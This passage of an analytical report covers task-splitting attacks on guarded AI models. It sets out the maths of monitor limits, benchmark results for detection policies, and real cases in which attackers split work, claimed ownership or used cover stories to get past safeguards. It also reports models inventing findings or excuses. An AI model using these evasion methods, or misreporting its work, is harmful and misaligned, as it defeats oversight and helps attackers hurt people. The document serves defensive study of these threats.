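Suppose the cheat cannot do any of the multiplications without the tutor. On the same day, honest pupils ask for the first one 20 times, the second 12 times and the third 4 times. The tutor can stop the cheating by withholding any one multiplication, and withholding the third means refusing the fewest honest requests. But it can't tell which of the five requests for the third multiplication is the cheat's, so it has to refuse all five, including four from honest pupils. If it can refuse only one honest request on average, its best policy is to refuse that multiplication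 to everybody with a probability of one in four. The cheat then succeeds 75% of the time.

In general, let *B* be the expected number of honest requests the service is willing to refuse. For each task, find the operation that honest users request least often, and let *D* be the total number of those requests over all tasks. The lowest attack success rate the service can guarantee for every task is

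max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

In the example, *B* is 1 and *D* is 4. The researchers' dataset has 91 tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same operations. There, *D* is 1,998, so stopping every attack would mean refusing 17.54% of the honest requests. If the service may refuse only 1% of them, it can stop an attack on any given task about 6% of the time at most.

A defence can refuse far fewer honest requests if they arrive in recognisable, lasting groups. Suppose the pupils who practise compound interest use the same accounts all year, while the cheat's helpers use new ones. The tutor can refuse the third multiplication the first time an account appears and allow it after that. Each regular account loses one answer, and the helpers never get that multiplication done. With honest requests grouped in this way, stopping every attack on the 91 tasks requires refusing only 0.80% of honest requests,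 or one per task. If every honest request comes from a new account instead, the share refused returns to 17.54%.

Nobody knows how close real traffic is to either extreme, because public datasets do not record who pools answers. The researchers also simulated 800 random groupings between the two extremes. With 1% of the honest requests refused, the median attack success rate was 80%, and the rate was between 36% and 91% in 90% of the groupings. The favourable case therefore seems to need quite a lot of regularity.

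### Repeated attempts

Extra attempts give the attacker a large advantage, as they do in a long conversation. Suppose a task needs three operations and each attempt at one has an independent 20% chance of succeeding. The whole attack succeeds 0.8% of the time with one attempt at each operation, 71% with ten, and 97% with twenty. To stop an attacker who keeps trying, the service has to refuse at least one necessary operation every time, including when honest users request it.

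Honest users also retry. If everyone makes up to *R* attempts at an operation, a service that holds firm refuses each honest user *R* times instead of once. Let β be the share of honest requests that the service refuses, counting the retries. Let *d* be the share of honest users it would have to turn away completely to stop every attack. The lowest attack success rate it can guarantee is then

max(0, 1 − β / (*d*[*R* − (*R* − 1)β])).

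If the service refuses 1% of the honest requests, the formula gives the following attack success rates, in percent, for the two extreme groupings.

| Attempts per operation | Honest users in lasting groups (*d* = 0.80%) | Honest users on new accounts (*d* = 17.54%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 94.3 |
| 2 | 37.1 | 97.1 |
| 5 | 74.8 | 98.9 |
| 16 | 92.1 | 99.6 |

At any fixed low rate of false refusals, attack success approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, and the benefit of lasting groups disappears.

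The result depends on counting refusals rather than people. If *f* is the share of honest users who never get their answer, the limit becomes max(0, 1 − *f*/*d*) for any number of attempts. On that measure, a service with lasting groups could stop every attack by turning away 0.8% of its honest users, provided attackers could not get lasting accounts. Those users would be worse off, because the service would refuse them repeatedly.

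An attacker who retries also learns whether each request got through, but the service never learns whether a refusal stopped an attack or an honest user. In simulations, an attacker who adapted to the service's decisions had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one who did not.

### Ten policies on 91 tasks

To test real monitors, the researchers wrote programming tasks in cybersecurity and ran them only in a sandbox. They kept a task if guarded models refused the whole task, a weak unguarded model could not complete it alone, and the pieces, answered separately, passed automatic tests and worked together. Of 491 tasks, 262 met these conditions. The other 229 failed because some pieces, or their combination, did not work. The success rates below therefore apply to tasks known to split well.

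The final set of 91 tasks needs 365 operations. Language models wrote the 11,393 matched honest requests, and the researchers checked that the answer to each passed the same test as the answer to the attacker's request.

The comparison covered ten policies, including no defence. Each policy was allowed to refuse at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The table gives percentages for a single attempt on the main test tasks, a subset of the 91.

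| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched honest requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 |
| Guard model on single requests | 100 | 0 |
| Copying decisions from similar earlier requests | 100 | 0 |
| Clustering across accounts | 100 | 0 |
| Judging a ledger of neutral descriptions | 100 | 0 |
| Judging a running summary | 97.6 | 0.64 |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6 | 1.32 |
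| Judging earlier requests beside known harmful tasks | 94.4 | 1.38 |
| Matching requests to known operations | 93.9 | 1.42 |
| Exact knowledge of every request's operation | 0 | 22.3 |

Every policy either let nearly all the attacks through or refused too many honest requests. On 11 families of tasks not used to build the defences, the policies that kept to both limits let through at least 99% of attacks on the first attempt. When honest requests for the same operations were plentiful, a second attempt raised this to 100%. The monitors did better when there was only one honest request per attack request. The running summary then limited attack success to 40% on the first attempt, but this rose to 84% by the fifth.

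Five of the eight scoring methods were good at separating requests for the tasks' operations from ordinary traffic, with an AUROC of about 0.97 to 0.99. But across 1,381 settings, the monitors refused attack requests at a median of only 1.03 times the rate for matched honest ones. The policy with exact knowledge of operations could stop every attack only by treating all users as one coalition. When it kept a separate record for each linkable group, attackers with new accounts always succeeded. A hypothetical monitor that also had information about who pooled the answers would stop every attack without refusing anyone else.

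The test's design guarantees part of this result. The researchers rotated the attacker's role evenly among the requests for each operation, so a monitor could not benefit from differences in wording. The test therefore measures what happens when attackers and honest users are indistinguishable, but not how often that is the case. Four of the monitors also relied on a model with only 2 billion parameters, and a stronger model might use the available clues better.

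The choice of honest users also explains much of the disagreement with earlier results. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) described a monitor for untraceable traffic that caught more than 76% of malicious aims with a false-alarm rate below 0.2%. The honest requests in their test came mainly from general collections of instructions, so probably few asked for the same things as the attacks. In the newer test, which has the same lead author, TwinGate had no usable setting. The version tested read less than 5% of each request, but fixing this did not help it distinguish attack requests from matched honest ones. Brown and colleagues also tested their clustering monitor with harmless traffic that was mostly ordinary programming.

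A service may not need to meet the 1% limit, because the limit applies only to people who want the same operations as an attacker. If such requests made up 0.061% of honest traffic, as in one of the simulations, the policy with exact knowledge could stop every attack on the 11 new families by refusing about one honest request in 6,500. Many companies might accept that, but the refusals would all fall on the same small group, who would have about a quarter of their requests refused. A real service would also have to list the dangerous tasks and their operations in advance.

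### How unlinkable accounts really are

Large operations often leave traces that link their accounts, although the theory assumes that attackers' accounts leave no useful trace. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic still connected the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other data attached to the requests.

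Those campaigns involved over 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account, which gave Anthropic a lot of evidence. The split tasks in *Hidden in Plain Sight* needed six subtasks on average. An attacker who sends each one from a different account leaves far fewer patterns to find.

The text of the requests can also help identify who wrote them. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to match real conversations without names to earlier ones by the same users. They correctly matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of coding-agent users, but for at most about 10% of users of a general chat service. Rewriting the text to hide its style made little difference.

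This weakens the assumption that accounts cannot be linked, especially for programmers who keep returning to the same project. But the method also wrongly matched up to 10% of the users who had no earlier conversations on file, which is far too many for a service that wants to block people based on these matches. The method also has much less information to match when someone opens an account for one short request.

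The theory also assumes that attackers can retry freely, and new accounts are cheap in practice. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that a fake phone verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers need photo ID, in the year to July 2025. An attack with six subtasks and up to five attempts at each would need at most 30 accounts, which would cost about $8 at the American price and $148 at the Japanese one. These prices are for online platforms in general, and AI services may check more carefully. Still, a phone check alone is unlikely to deter a small attack. The price difference matters more for a network of 20,000 accounts, which would cost $5,200 at the American price and almost $100,000 at the Japanese one.

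### Identity checks and privacy

A stricter identity check makes new accounts scarce and gives honest users lasting ones. Both changes should help, according to the theory. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* rules, one person can verify only one account or organisation, using a physical government ID. In April 2025, Singh reported in *Business Standard* that an ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, which is about four a year.

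Even a perfect identity check only limits how many accounts one person can have. The tutor's three classmates could all verify their accounts and still pool their answers. An attacker working alone may be able to buy verified accounts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a seller whose TikTok accounts had apparently already passed China's national identity check. Identity checks therefore make attacks more expensive and riskier, but they don't show the service which requests belong together.

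The checks require honest users to give up some privacy. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, some users may have to show a physical ID and take a live selfie, which an outside company, Persona, collects and holds. Anthropic says that it uses the data only to confirm identity and does not train models on it. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a policy change affecting flagged accounts would apply to a small subset of users, and that Persona's data retention had already drawn criticism. Some people cannot be verified, because OpenAI accepts IDs only from supported countries and does not override a failed check by hand, although people who fail keep their existing access.

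Many people have good reasons to keep their requests from being linked, for example when they ask about an illness or a legal problem. Pham and colleagues describe commercial proxies that remove identifying data before passing a question on. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) proposes a network that would also conceal the question, the answer and the fact that the user had asked anything. An honest person who uses such a tool may look to a monitor like a new account every time. This is the case in which a service has to refuse the largest number of honest users for the same level of safety, and that number rises as more of them protect their privacy this way.

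But a service doesn't necessarily need to know people's names. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites a classic result by Douceur that, without a central authority, one party can always pose as many. The authority could be a government that already holds people's records and issues each person a limited number of anonymous tokens per website and period. The tokens would limit retries, but the site still could not link one person's visits. SyRA, another system the paper mentions, gives each person one pseudonym per service. A monitor could then link all of a person's requests to a service without learning who they were, and other services could not track them. SyRA seems better suited to catching split tasks, although Pham and colleagues' results suggest that a long history under one pseudonym might eventually reveal the person behind it.

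### Restricting operations and controlling their use

A service can also reserve sensitive operations for people it has vetted. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares this to the checks banks make on new customers. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes tiers of access to cybersecurity abilities, with the most permissive model reserved for vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. The company warns of limits on uses it can't observe well, such as access through other companies' platforms or under agreements not to keep data. The application form for a related programme, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, says the measures are not expected to prevent all misuse.

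Access tiers could work well against a task with at least one specialised step, because withholding a single necessary step is enough to block the task. Unvetted attackers could not obtain that step however often they tried, and honest specialists could still apply for access. Tiers would not help if every step were as ordinary as multiplication, because there would be no specialised step to reserve for vetted users.

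The service could instead control what happens to its answers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* suggests restricted tools, sandboxes and controlled release, but tests none of them. If an agent works only inside the provider's environment, the provider has a record of how its results fit together and can block the last step. This protection ends once users can copy the results out, as they can with any text answer. A school can use a simpler control by having pupils do the graded exercise in class, so it doesn't need to know which pupil asked the tutor which question.

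## What task splitting has given real attackers

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who attacked models and recorded everything that happened. The record of real attacks is patchier, consisting mainly of prompt logs that criminals left exposed, AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned, and police statements. It probably also misses the best examples, because a well-split task looks like ordinary traffic and a careful attacker may never be noticed.

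### Prompt logs from criminals' machines

The most direct evidence comes from an analysis that Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, published in August 2026. It covered prompt logs and other files from machines that ran AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed the files online, and they mostly used closed commercial models.

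Talos found that splitting risky work across sessions and files effectively bypassed the models' protections. Users also relied on cruder methods, such as claiming to own the systems they were attacking, or describing the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty (a scheme in which a company pays people to report flaws). Some wrote a blanket authorisation into the tool's memory to avoid repeating it. Talos saw no sophisticated disguises and concluded that the safeguards gave little protection.

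Talos does not count how many users relied on each method or how often it worked, so the methods are hard to rank. Mascellino (2026) puts splitting in the headline, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, but Talos describes ownership claims as one of the most common methods. Cruder methods may also be overrepresented in the sample, since people who leave their logs exposed are probably less careful than other attackers.

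The clearest case of splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit for automated intrusions. Its operators divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialised agents with 15 written playbooks, so no agent had the full objective. They also worded the instructions neutrally. The operators broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found almost no sign that the agents refused. Talos infers that this was because of the splitting, which is plausible given how rarely the agents in *Hidden in Plain Sight* refused isolated subtasks. But the neutral wording may have been enough, and nobody tried the same campaign as a single request for comparison.

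Another user, who seemed to know little about programming, asked a model for help with stress-testing a home network. The model built a tool that floods a target with traffic, and objected only when later messages showed what the tool was for. It kept objecting after that, but the basic tool already existed, and the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The user may not have split the task on purpose, and the false story at the start was much of the reason the model helped.

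In a bulk-email operation, a model called the plan "phishing-adjacent" but stopped objecting when the user claimed that the recipients were former customers. It also made up an innocent explanation for dataset names that suggested the claim was false. Yong and Bach found similar behavior in experiments where nobody had lied to the model.

Some refusals held. One model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. Another user argued at length with a model that kept refusing, then switched to an uncensored one and had no need to split the task. The uncensored model helped find and exploit flaws in apps that run inside Telegram, and in at least one case copied a database with more than 1,300 users. Stricter refusals would also affect honest security testers, who ask for much the same things. In IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*,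 Biasini of Talos finds it hard to see how a model could support these testers and still keep criminals out.

Talos concludes that users' existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI. Skilled users built effective attack platforms, while novices got tools that worked, though not well, and couldn't improve them. The email operator, whom Talos rates as experienced with mail but not with programming, ran a system whose message authentication failed throughout the recorded period. Another user had a model try about 1.9 million passwords without logging in once. Talos rated skill by reading the logs, so an analyst who knew that a project had failed might have rated its owner lower.

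### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more ambitious operation. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, it mapped the group's activity, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims.

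The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part, so the case doesn't show how much the splitting contributed. The case also differs from the laboratory version, in which the guarded model receives only fragments. According to Anthropic, Claude itself divided the work among other instances of Claude, while separate software tracked the campaign. If so, at least one instance may have been given fairly broad information about the operation and complied because of the cover story.

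Task splitting hid the campaign only temporarily. Anthropic reports that the sustained attack eventually triggered detection, and that at its peak the group was sending thousands of requests, several per second.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. But Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the software was the hardest part and that people did it. He estimated that the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

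Outside experts raised several doubts:

- **Missing evidence.** The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an attack. As University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains, other organisations use these to find out whether the same attackers have hit them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with partners.
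- **Novelty and autonomy.** Beaumont also said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement a marketing stunt, as Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had really accelerated.
- **Attribution.** Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model, and suggested that it might have wanted to be seen. Klein pointed to overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, the choice of targets, office-like working hours and a pause during a Chinese holiday. He said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

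These doubts are mostly about who ran the campaign and how much of it was new, not whether the operators split the work. But Easterly also asked for the prompts and the failures, which outsiders would need to judge whether splitting made a difference. MITRE, an American organisation that keeps a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, lists the group's methods for getting past Claude's safeguards together as separate tasks, crafted prompts and false personas. Its entry appears to follow Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

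Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated now operates this way. It also describes a different kind of harm, which no single exchange revealed. One user was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers through price requests, tender documents and supplier searches that Anthropic calls "individually mundane". In another case, a studio used Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play.

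Neither case requires a plan to split a task. Buying equipment involves routine requests whoever the customer is, and a dating scam consists of friendly conversations. Some harmful work is normally done in harmless-looking steps, which complicates the case that researchers cite most often.

### Separate questions in Las Vegas

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded and injured seven people. The local sheriff said there was "clear evidence" that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack (ABC News, *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports that he looked for information on explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

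Brown and colleagues use the case to introduce decomposition attacks, and stress that he asked these questions instead of asking how to build a bomb. They similarly interpret a second case, in which people applied for jobs under false identities and had language models write cover letters and answer interview questions.

The police found a list of questions, which is weak evidence that he split up a forbidden request to avoid a refusal. Tom's Hardware reports that he asked the questions over about an hour, and they were openly about explosives and guns. Someone who had never thought about a chatbot's safeguards might type the same list into a search engine. A refusal followed by the same request in pieces, or related questions spread over several accounts, would be better evidence of a strategy. The job applications are also weak evidence of one, since honest applicants ask for help with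 cover letters and interviews too.

Whether the user split the task on purpose matters less for defence, because a monitor would receive the same requests either way. In this case, a monitor that judged the account's requests together could have examined an hour of related questions. Intent does matter for estimating how many attackers use splitting as a strategy. Brown and colleagues call such attacks common in practice. That may well be true of harm spread over ordinary requests, but the Las Vegas case is weak evidence for deliberate splitting.

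It is also unclear how much ChatGPT added. Tom's Hardware reports that some of the answers were crucial to the plan, but information may be crucial and still easy to find elsewhere, like a state's fireworks laws. Experts interviewed for the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role should cause concern.

### What help from a guarded model adds

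Real cases rarely show what the attacker could have done without the guarded model. Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Divide, Consult, Conquer*. They gave cybersecurity tasks to open models that no longer refused anything, and let those models consult a stronger guarded model, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, which received only fragments of each task.

The researchers counted a task only if the strong model could solve it but refused it under an added safety policy, and the open model failed it in three attempts with the same software but no help. The tasks came from CyBench, a set of hacking-competition exercises, and BountyBench, which uses known flaws in real software. The table shows how many of the qualifying tasks each open model solved with help, also in up to three attempts.

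| Open model | CyBench, help from GPT-5.5 | CyBench, help from Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, help from GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, help from Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

The results depend heavily on the open model's own ability. Gemma-4-31B gained far more than the smaller Gemma model, but size isn't the only factor, since Muse-Glimmer is nearly as large and gained nothing on BountyBench. On one task that both attempted, Gemma-4-31B succeeded after three requests for help, while Muse-Glimmer failed even after 27. Talos similarly found that people got more out of AI if they were already competent.

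The gains look smaller as a share of the full benchmarks. Gemma-4-31B solved 14 of BountyBench's 43 tasks alone, and help from GPT-5.5 raised its total to 17. Some of the gains may also be luck. If the open model had a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row 73% of the time, which would make the task eligible. It would then have a 27% chance of solving the task in three more unaided attempts. The experiment did not include a second round of unaided attempts to measure this effect. Luck does not produce gains in every case, though, since Muse's result was zero out of 22.

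The cybersecurity tests used an added safety policy, stricter than the one these services apply to such tasks. Without it, the strong models solved the tasks with their ordinary safeguards on, so a real attacker could have asked them directly. The results show that splitting can defeat the stricter policy, but not that anyone currently needs to split these tasks.

The tests on biological weapons were more realistic in this respect, because GPT-5.5 blocked direct requests. A specialist wrote scoring guides, and a language model used them to rate answers out of 100. Gemma-4-31B averaged 62.3 by itself, 75.3 with the supporting software and instructions, and 83.1 when it could also consult GPT-5.5. Access to GPT-5.5 accounted for 7.8 points of the 20.8-point rise. The rest came from the software and instructions, which included information about the scoring.

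Consulting GPT-5.5 helped most with knowledge with many legitimate uses and hardly at all when the question itself revealed a harmful purpose, as the harmless-parts explanation predicts. Russinovich and colleagues caution that a higher score means a better written answer, which may not make anyone more able to carry out what it describes.

### Whether attackers need it

The main objection to worrying about task splitting is that attackers have easier options. Brown and colleagues accept this for most of the tasks in existing safety tests, which someone could complete with a web search or an open model without safeguards. Attackers in the Talos logs also often needed only to falsely claim ownership or switch models.

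Weak models do poorly on harder tasks when they work alone, however. The weak model scored close to chance on Brown and colleagues' filtered questions, and Gemma-4-31B had failed every task in the table before it got help. Two biology cases from Anthropic's 2026 report show that switching models works better for some users than for others. In one, a platform for researchers sent requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. In the other, the safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models confined a researcher to two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that this researcher got only limited, mainly clerical help, though it was assessing its own safeguards. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers in either case intended harm.

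How much a guarded model helps an attacker depends on how much more capable it is than the best model the attacker can use freely. On CyBench, the smaller Gemma failed alone on 21 tasks where GPT-5.5 might have helped, and it solved only two of them with that help. The larger Gemma failed alone on 14 such tasks and solved eight with help. An open model as capable as GPT-5.5 would leave no tasks for GPT-5.5 to help with. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that larger open models could gain even more from such help, but this can hold only until they no longer need it. Splitting is probably most useful to attackers whose own model can combine the answers but can't produce them.

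The share of tasks solved is also a narrow measure of uplift. Anthropic considers speed, scale and depth as well, and says that none of the cyber operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. The operations did need less labour, and some breaches took only two or three hours. A search engine can answer an attacker's question, but it can't do the work of Klein's team of ten. The objection is therefore weaker for agents than for chat, although an uncensored open model can do some of that work. The hackers in the Talos logs mostly chose closed models even though uncensored ones were available, which suggests that the closed models gave them some advantage, if only convenience.

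Splitting should matter most when the guarded model refuses the whole task even with a cover story, no freely available model can do the task, and the attacker can combine the pieces. Few of the documented cases clearly meet all three conditions. In the Talos logs, the cover story alone was often enough. If developers make models harder to fool this way, attackers will have more reason to split their tasks, as Brown and colleagues' results on GPT-5 suggest.
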